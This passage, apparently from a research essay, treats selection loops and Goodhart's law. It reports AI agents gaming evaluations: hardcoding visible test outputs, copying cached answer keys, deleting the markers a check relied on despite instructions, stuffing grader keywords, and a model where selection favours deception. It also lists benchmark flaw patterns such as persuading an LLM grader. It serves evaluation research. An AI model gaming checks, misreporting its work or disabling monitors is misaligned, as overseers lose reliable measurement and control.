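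A developer who accepts some useless changes may still want to know how much the system has improved. The easiest correction is to *shrink* the winner's lead by multiplying it by h², which the developer can estimate from the results on individual tasks without further runs.

Shrinking can change the ranking only if some scores are more reliable than others. In the example with a true spread of 2 points, a 9-point lead on the 100-task test shrinks to 1.2 points, while a 4-point lead on the 1,600-task test shrinks to 2.9, so the candidate with the 4-point lead is the better choice.

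A more direct correction is to test the starting version and the final version on items that the loop has never used. Hu and Tang compared both methods on 151 runs with 16 selection items, in which the real gain averaged 6.2 points:

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average overstatement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own scores | 0 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrunk scores | 0 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
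| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error. Shrinking removed most of the overstatement on average, but it was still wrong by up to 8.5 points within a setting. Shrinking also cannot remove luck the incumbent has built up on a reused set, because that luck affects every candidate's comparison in the same way.

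Testing on 64 unused items takes about a tenth as much testing as the loop already does on its candidates, and it is the better remedy if the developer can spare the items. But the error is still 5.7 points, almost as large as the average gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The developer also has to avoid using the new scores to choose candidates, because that would bring back the winner's curse.

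*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a method called SIREN for use after a search has produced a shortlist of candidates. It needs a pool of questions that the search did not use. SIREN randomly splits the pool in half, uses one half to give each candidate a weight, and calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. It also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the scores and the weights.

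SIREN's result is the expected score of a candidate picked at random according to these weights, and it can differ a lot from the winner's score. In the main experiments, the weights were proportional to e raised to the power of the score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two candidates with accuracies of 40% and 30% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer who intends to deploy only the top candidate would need a rule that gives it much more weight.

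In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the best candidate's score was on average 1 to 3 points higher than the reference value for SIREN's rule, but much of that gap may exist because the best candidate really is better than the weighted average. When each method was compared with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The shortlists had 6 or 10 candidates and the pools had more than 1,000 questions, so there was little luck to correct. SIREN's confidence intervals may still be useful, but most of the accuracy probably comes from having a large set of unused questions.

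### Measuring a change where nothing has changed

The formulas for luck depend on assumptions about the errors. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) check for luck directly by putting an unchanged model through the same evaluation as the trained ones. Any improvement the unchanged model appears to make must be measurement error. They call this model's result a *measured null*.

Xu and colleagues audited claims that a model had learned to solve new problems by training on its own answers. A common method counts a problem as new if the original model failed it in all 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. When they tested the same Qwen3-8B model twice without this training, it appeared to have learned to solve 7 of the 25 competition mathematics problems it had failed the first time, or 28%. Chance can explain this result. A model that solves a problem in 0.5%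 of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128.

Requiring two successes would exclude all seven problems, since each had been solved only once, but it does not eliminate false positives. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of the eligible problems still counted as new abilities under the stricter rule. Estimating this false-positive rate reliably takes repeated evaluations. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, estimates ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to bring them all within 2 percentage points of the final figure.

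Xu and colleagues then combined eleven evaluations of the original model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and ran a statistical test on each problem separately. When they applied this method to the unchanged model, it showed no improvement. Among the 22 problems that the original model had solved at most five times, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 problems per run, while three forms of self-training improved results on at most 2. On the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the difference was not significant. The audit covers one family of models and only three rounds of training, so it does not show that self-training can never teach new abilities.

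Some changes were too large to be luck. One form of self-training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems it had solved before. In comparable tests of the unchanged model, the median number of such losses was 8.

A study that trains several versions of one model can measure how much scores vary by chance with almost no extra testing, since each version's starting evaluation is another test of the same unchanged model. A developer running a selection loop can measure this by entering 16 identical copies of the current best model. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between attempts, the best copy will, on average, score about 5.3 points above the mean, so a similar lead is little evidence that a real candidate is better. This check cannot measure how much a candidate benefited from the particular tasks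 in the test, because identical copies have the same strengths and weaknesses.

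## Why stronger selection favours cheating

Repeating a test averages out luck, but it doesn't remove the gain from cheating, because a reliable trick works every time. Cheating also becomes more common among the winners as selection gets stricter. A trick too rare among candidates to affect an ordinary test can decide the result of a large search.

### A trick used by 1 candidate in 1,000

Suppose that capability follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. Luck doesn't affect scores, so an honest candidate's score equals its capability. One candidate in 1,000 has found a trick that adds 5 points to its score. On average, these cheats are as capable as the honest candidates.

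| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one cheats | Average capability of the best honest candidate | Average capability of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 4.4 | 2.5 |

With 10,000 candidates, about ten cheat. The most capable of these ten has a capability of about 1.5 and a score of about 6.5, so it outscores an honest candidate with a capability of 3.9. The developer has tested 10,000 candidates but selected one no more capable than the best of ten. Testing 100,000 helps again, but only because the developer can then choose from about 100 cheats. Once cheats fill the top places, the loop effectively searches only the cheats, a thousandth of the population.

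The share of cheats rises steeply with the score. Cheats make up 4% of the candidates that score above 2 points, 42% of those above 3 and 96% of those above 4. About 1 honest candidate in 32,000 scores above 4, compared with 84% of cheats, because a cheat can reach that score with any capability above −1.

A smaller trick does less damage. If it added only 1 point, a cheat would win about 3% of searches with 10,000 candidates, which is still 30 times the share of cheats in the population.

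### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, and a selection loop can suffer from all of them.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the winner's curse. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. This happens with every imperfect measure, but a developer can predict the size of the effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart to overcome, because a statistical correction is often enough.

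*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores outside the range in which the developer checked the measure. The relationship between score and goal found within that range may have been only approximately right, or it may change completely outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The 5-point trick is another example. A developer who checked 300 ordinary candidates would probably find that score and capability always match, yet a score above 4 is mainly evidence of cheating. *Embedded Agency* warns that this kind is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

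*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a learned grader that rewards long answers. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length alone gives longer answers of the same quality. A language model that edits candidates to raise their scores can easily make this mistake.

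*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. In the standard example, a story about colonial India, the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A candidate that works out how its grader operates and then aims at the score can also be such a party. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

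### When errors have heavy tails

The damage from strict selection depends largely on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses this with the formula M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error. For a selection score, G is capability and ξ combines test-specific skill, luck and the gain from cheating. Most of the paper's results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

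| Goal | Error | Correlation between measure and goal among top scorers | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Zero beyond a certain point | Levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Becomes negative, then approaches zero | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

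Normally distributed errors do little harm if they are small. The paper's rough rule is that a developer can safely keep a share of candidates as small as e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If ε is 0.2, that share is about 1 in 270,000.

Power-law errors can reverse the relationship. Suppose that only candidates with a score above m survive. A weak survivor must have had a large error to get that far, and with a power law, the larger an error already is, the further it tends to exceed the minimum required. The average score of survivors with capability g is

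*m + (m − g) / (β − 2)*

where β describes how fast the tail shrinks. If m is 2 and β is 4, survivors with a capability of 0 score 3 on average and those with a capability of 1 score 2.5. Among the survivors, the higher scorers are therefore less capable on average. With an exponential error, the expected excess is the same for everyone, so the score tells the developer nothing more about capability.

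El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is limited, stricter selection can do harm once the developer keeps a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal before selection. At a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too pessimistic in some other cases. In one of their examples, where the goal also had a heavy tail but a thinner one than the error, harm began only when the developer kept about 1 candidate in 4 million. If the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, strict selection works very well, because an extreme score usually comes from extreme capability.

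They also simulated selection by test score. They drew 100,000 settings for a simple recommendation algorithm and scored them with a test that underestimated how far past recommendations change a user's tastes. Test scores and true results had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best test score, 61,099, had a true result of only 986, although another setting had a true result of 56,539. The simulation is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it shows that the setting with the best test score can perform badly even when test scores and true results are strongly correlated overall.

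Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for selection above a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, the average true value of the selected candidates falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

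They also tested two reward models, which are language models trained to grade text. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. This is encouraging evidence about those graders, but the researchers could only infer the errors from the scores. They also think the errors probably depend on the true value.

When a benchmark has a maximum score, the errors often depend on capability. Copying the answer key gives almost any candidate full marks, so the weakest candidates gain the most. If the trick in the earlier example gave every cheating candidate the same top score, the winner among 10,000 candidates would be a random cheating candidate, with an average capability of 0 instead of 1.5.

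### Capability rises only with its covariance

According to the Price equation, with perfect copying, the average of any trait changes by that trait's covariance with relative fitness. This result requires no assumption about tails. Harris derives it by weighting each candidate by its share of the next generation and subtracting the old average from the new one.

If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. A variance can't be negative, so selection with perfect copying never lowers average fitness. For example, if three candidates leave 0, 1 and 2 copies, average fitness rises from 1 to 1.67. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The theorem doesn't apply to capability, whose covariance with fitness can be small, zero or negative.

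In the example with the 5-point trick, the average capability was 0 and the average gain from cheating 0.005 before selection. After one round, they depend on the share of candidates that the developer keeps:

| Share kept | Cheats among those kept | Average capability | Average gain from cheating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
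| 0.1% | 90% | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Since the starting averages were almost zero, the capability and cheating columns are also the covariances in the Price equation. The average score rises each time selection gets stricter, so a developer who watches only the score would think the strictest rule works best. But between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, the covariance with capability falls by three quarters and the covariance with cheating increases ninefold.

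Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when the error depends on the goal. Suppose that capability and error are both normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c. Under strict selection, each extra point of score then changes capability by about

*(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)*

The numerator is the covariance between capability and score. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, capability rises by 0.8 points. If the error varies less than capability, as it does here, the ratio is always positive.

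If the error varies more, the ratio can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, capability falls by a quarter of a point for each point the score rises. This could happen if weak candidates cheat a lot and strong ones hardly cheat. Heavy tails can make it worse. In an example where large errors occur with low values of the goal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that strict selection pushes the goal to its minimum.

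### Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors

In Harris's long-run model, people allocate computing power but do not control which successors a program proposes. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on that program. The possible programs form an infinite tree because a system that redesigns itself thoroughly will almost never return to an earlier design, whereas biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible.

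Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program proposes a single successor that is worse than itself, selection has nothing to choose from. Harris therefore has to assume *η-locking*, which means that every program has some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies. The copies preserve the best design found so far, and lines with higher fitness outgrow the others.

If fitness has an upper bound, it then approaches the highest value any program can reach. It can get there only if both its parts, capability and deception, reach their maximum, so both evolve. Suppose capability is worth up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 4. A line of capable, honest programs multiplies by 10 per generation, and an equally capable but deceptive line by 14. If both start with the same numbers, the deceptive line is 29 times as large after ten generations. Selection has made almost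 all the programs deceptive without making them less capable.

This result holds only if deception raises fitness. If the evaluators detected most deception and cut off the programs responsible, deception would lower fitness and selection would act against it. The model also assumes that deceptive programs are as good as honest ones at designing capable successors, which nobody has established.

Harris's proposal to base reproduction on automated tests would remove the reward for deceiving people. But the proof requires only that deception adds to fitness, so it also applies to any other trait that adds to fitness independently of capability. If the second part of fitness comes from exploiting faults in an automatic grader, the theorem predicts that programs will evolve to exploit those faults as fully as possible.

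Automatic grading may still be safer, since a program good at exploiting test code is probably less dangerous than one good at deceiving people. But automatic grading does not solve the problem of selecting for capability.

### Coding agents against automatic tests

Coding agents provide evidence on this, because automatic tests usually grade their work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a visible set of tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. The paper defines the *reward hacking gap* as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

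The researchers work at Weco AI, a company that builds such agents. Three of the four helped to develop AIDE, one of the search methods in the study. But AIDE did badly in the study, so there is little sign of bias towards the company's own method.

Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps. This is the negative relationship between capability and error that can make selection harmful. Larger tasks also led to larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in code length, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although code length explained only 21% of the variation.

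One run resembles the example with the 5-point trick. The task was to write a C compiler. An AIDE search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and looked up their expected outputs in a table. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

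Such deliberate exploits were rare, and much more of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. In one database task, an agent passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for joining tables did not give the code for grouping rows the information it needed. This is closer to test-specific skill than to cheating. A developer who selected by visible score would choose badly in either case, but the gap overstates how often agents cheat.

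A compiler built without SpecBench supports this reading. Claude's C Compiler, which an AI model wrote under human supervision, had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs well but often accepted invalid ones, because its developers' tests had never checked whether it rejected them.

Searching longer did not reliably close the gap, which persisted throughout the search. In several settings, the worst cases became worse. The typical gap changed little with Autoresearch, a method that always keeps the candidate with the best visible score.

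An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found a clearer trend. Three models tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips in the Kernel-Bench benchmark. The visible score was the speed of each program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible speed improved but the hidden speed did not, or if the hidden test failed. By this measure, reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of search to 57.8% after 100.

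The direction of this trend is more reliable than the exact figures. The study's summary describes them as shares of results with reward hacking, while the main text describes them as the gap between visible and hidden success rates. The study also gives an overall rate of 73.8% for Kernel-Bench without explaining how this fits with the 57.8% at the end of the search. Some of these results may not involve cheating, since a program can be genuinely faster without noticeably speeding up the training of a whole model. Others clearly raise the score illegitimately, for example by switching off calculations that training needs. Cheating fell under AIDE², so more search doesn't always increase it, but the study supports the worry that a long search finds the easy real improvements early and then exploits weaknesses in the test.

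### Choosing at random from the top

If the highest scores are suspicious, a developer can select less strictly. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule for AI agents that choose between actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from a set of actions that are usually acceptable, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%.

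A developer can choose a candidate in the same way. In the example with 10,000 candidates, the top 1% has about 90 honest candidates and 10 cheats. The honest ones have an average capability of 2.7 and the cheats average about 0, so a random pick has an average capability of about 2.4, compared with only 1.5 for the top scorer. The random pick still has a 10% chance of being a cheat, and the developer gives up the honest candidate with a capability of 3.9.

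The rule works because it limits each candidate's chance of being chosen to at most 1/q times its chance in a random draw from the population. If a share p of the population cheats, the chance of choosing a cheat is at most p/q, here 0.001 / 0.01 = 10%. Similarly, the expected amount of any harm that the score leaves out is at most 1/q times the population average, as long as the harm is never negative. As *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of all rules with such a limit.

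Limiting each candidate separately matters because a limit on the average change can be too weak. Developers who train language models on a learned reward often use a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved, on average, from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards have a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. It does this by producing outputs with enormous rewards slightly more often than the original model did. A quantilizer can make those outputs at most 1/q times as likely as they were originally.

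A quantilizer is otherwise just a weaker optimiser, and a developer can also weaken selection by testing fewer candidates. Keeping the best of 100 candidates gives an average capability of 2.3, almost as good as a random pick from the top 1% of 10,000, and takes a hundredth as many tests. The random pick makes most sense if the developer has already tested all 10,000.

Both methods assume that cheats are rare before selection. If 1 candidate in 100 cheated instead of 1 in 1,000, cheats would make up about 95% of the top 1%, and a random pick from that group would have an average capability of only 0.3. The developer therefore has to choose a q well above the share of cheats, but that share is usually unknown. If q is too large, the developer gives up capability unnecessarily. In the original example, a random pick from the top 10% has an average capability of only 1.7.

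The assumption is also hard to maintain when selection is repeated. Suppose the developer keeps the whole top 1% and fills the next generation with exact copies. Cheats now make up 10% of the population instead of 0.1%. If the developer selects the top 1% again, it consists entirely of cheats, and its average capability falls from 2.4 to about 1.75. Agents that rewrite themselves to raise their scores may reach this point sooner, because they look for tricks while producing the candidates, before the developer has selected anything.

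## How candidates score without doing the task

Strict selection favours a trick only if the test has a fault that makes the trick work. Researchers have found such faults in almost every part of a test, including the simulated world, the stored answers and the program that counts the points. They don't always agree on what counts as cheating.

### Three criteria for cheating

A developer can judge a suspicious score by any of three criteria:

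- The *rule criterion* counts it as cheating if the candidate broke a stated rule.
- The *skill criterion* counts it as cheating if the candidate bypassed the skill that the developer means to measure.
- The *transfer criterion* counts it as cheating if the gain vanishes outside the test, for example on similar tasks with a different grader.

All three condemn a candidate that copies a forbidden answer key, but they disagree about other cases:

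| Case | Breaks a stated rule | Bypasses the skill | Gain vanishes outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an answer key against instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fills its answers with the grader's favourite phrases | No | Yes | Yes, with a different grader |
| Repairs a fault properly, but with a forbidden library | Yes | No | No |
| Knows a library that half the tasks happen to use | No | No | Mostly |

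*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real instance of the favourite-phrases case, in a loop that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions. The agent reviewed contract clauses and explained its findings, and a language model graded each explanation against a human reviewer's. The grader gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser, another language model, rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in the contracts. No rule prohibited the passage, so by the rule criterion this was a legitimate improvement.

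The rule criterion is the easiest to apply, but it covers only the tricks that the developer thought to forbid. It also disqualifies the candidate that used a forbidden library, which may be deserved, but that candidate is still good at repairing faults. A developer can measure transfer without a list of rules, but the transfer criterion also flags honest test-specific skill and misses any trick that works on many tests. For example, stock phrases that raise scores from one language-model grader may well raise scores from others.

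The skill criterion matters most for selection because the developer wants to know whether the score reflects capability. It also takes the most work to apply, since someone has to decide which skill the test should measure and then find out how the candidate earned its points.

### Is finding a loophole a sign of intelligence?

Some loopholes are hard to find, so one could object that a candidate that exploits one has shown the intelligence the developer is looking for. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) give this view some support. They collected 32 accounts from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them, many by exploiting loopholes. They call a result creative if it is original and effective, and they note that people call lawyers creative for finding loopholes in the law.

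When candidates come from random changes, however, the credit for a clever solution belongs to the search rather than the candidate. In one of the collected experiments, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within their lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the answers at random in each generation so that no network could inherit them. But their program always alternated food and poison. The best networks that evolved were simpler than the researchers wanted. They had almost no connections, ignored most of their sensory input, and just alternated between eating and not eating, which was right every time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

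The objection is stronger for language-model agents, which can work out how a grader operates by reading and experimenting. That takes skill, but a loophole often gives full marks whether it was hard or easy to find, so the score doesn't measure the skill. A descendant that inherits the trick may not have the skill either. A developer who values the ability can test it directly by asking candidates to find faults in a test, which makes finding a loophole the intended task rather than cheating.

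### The simulator

Many of the cases in the collection involve simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues chose standout examples from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across land. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures rather than ones with useful limbs. They gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before the scoring began.

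Peter Krcah's first attempt to fix a similar problem failed. He wanted creatures that jump, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well just by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures with a heavy "head" on top of a long pole improved their scores almost tenfold by flipping over as they fell, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

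These creatures exploited a badly chosen measurement, but others exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims's program for evolving swimmers made small errors in calculating movement, which added up when a body part moved quickly. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and swam unrealistically fast. In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Selection produced creatures with only a few cells, which could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back up, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor.

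In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Evolution almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulation recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. The experience led to ideas about using evolution to find bugs in software, since it can expose loopholes that testers want to find.

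Fixing one fault in a model may only reveal another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

### Different behaviour inside the test

A candidate can also score well by behaving differently during the test. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise.

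The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test didn't reveal how fast they normally replicated. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

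Repeating such a test helps less when the behaviour is rarer. An organism that shows the behaviour half the time would pass five independent tests only 3% of the time, but one that shows it a tenth of the time would pass all five 59% of the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

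### The target data

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It changes the code and gives more offspring to versions that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

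In a third case, researchers stored the correct outputs in text files and scored each program by how closely its output matched them. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring function gave full marks when it had no file to compare.

The deletion also gave perfect scores to the other programs, which had neither done the task nor cheated. When all scores are equal, a loop can only choose parents at random. Giving each candidate a fresh copy of the data stops it from changing other candidates' scores, though not necessarily its own.

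Candidates that compete directly can affect one another's scores too. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at UT Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board that included the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The move passes the rule criterion because the board had no edge, but winning that way took no skill at five-in-a-row.

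### Credit assignment

A loop that builds a system from many parts has to assign credit for a success among them. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976, used rules of thumb, including rules for changing its own rules, and rated the worth of its rules and other concepts. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes these ratings in Eurisko's fleet designs for the game Traveller. The energy gun's rating started at 500 and eventually fell to 100, while the ratings of more valuable weapons rose towards the maximum of 1,000. Each concept also had a record of its creator, which was always Lenat at first but increasingly the rule that had produced the concept.

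One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team could not see why until they monitored it carefully. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

If five rules each find four valuable conjectures, and every conjecture earns each listed discoverer 1 point, the five rules get 4 points each. A sixth rule that finds none but adds its own name to all 20 gets 20 points. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent. A developer could expose it by switching off one rule at a time, because removing a rule like H59 would not reduce the number of discoveries. A loop that combines pieces of several agent harnesses can have the same fault if it credits every piece present in a successful run.

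### The answer key

A candidate can score well without any skill at the task if it can read the answers. In Wahi's early loops, the agents could open files, and their working folders still contained results from earlier tests, including the expected answers, which the agents found and copied. They scored 47 out of 47 on a test of contract analysis. Without the files and tools, they scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). Across six tests, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while scores without access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

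The cached answers may not explain the whole 31.9-point difference. Some agents without tools got stuck trying to use them until a change to their instructions fixed this, so in the clean environment they may have lost some points they could have earned honestly. Chance probably explains little of the difference, since repeating a test usually changed the result by no more than one case.

One faulty case out of the 47 exposed the cheating. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. These agents gave that answer, which no honest agent would give.

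Published results have had the same fault. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%, or more if it could have solved some of those tasks itself.

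A wrong answer key can also do harm. In another of Wahi's loops, a software error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the grader counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

### Self-reports

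Some tests rely on a record that the candidate itself produces. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give a clear example of how this can fail. Their loop takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead:

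1. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of being the parent, and having many children lowers it.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
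4. The new agent takes the test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had gained tools for editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, and they had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The loop did worse without an archive, and also when the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents.

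Much of this gain carried over to other conditions. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the original agent scored 14.2%, the agent evolved on SWE-bench 28.9%, and an agent evolved on Polyglot itself 30.7%. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent, so some of its improvement was probably specific to Polyglot.

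Cheating appeared when Zhang and colleagues instead used the loop to evolve agents that made fewer false claims about using tools. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without having used the tool. In one case it claimed that a set of software tests had passed when it had never run them. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn 1 point for showing no such imitation and, only then, up to 1 more for using tools consistently.

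One agent, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67 without cheating. Its improvements included removing claims of tool use from its output when it had not used the tool. Number 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still make false claims, but the check could no longer detect them. This was cheating by all three criteria, and a loop that kept only the top scorer would have kept number 114.

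Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during rewriting. This made cheating less common, but the agents could still edit the record the check relied on.

Some checks also gave a good score when evidence was missing, as GenProg's tests did for an empty list and for deleted target files. Wahi reports a similar failure in a loop for improving a language-model grader. The optimiser replaced the grader's scoring guide with a placeholder, and the grader stopped producing readable ratings, so the program recorded 3 out of 5 for each missing one. These 3s were closer to the human ratings, on average, than the grader's original 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken grader. Treating missing evidence as a failure would have prevented all these results.

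### An audit of ten benchmarks

To find out how vulnerable current tests are, Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. They built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, search it for flaws and write a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The search follows eight flaw patterns that the researchers drew from past incidents:

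| Flaw pattern | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The candidate can change the environment in which the grader works |
| Available answers | The candidate can reach the solutions |
| Code execution | The grader runs code or data that the candidate supplies |
| Influence on a language-model grader | Text in the answer can persuade the grader to give a higher score |
| Weak matching | An answer can pass by containing the expected words |
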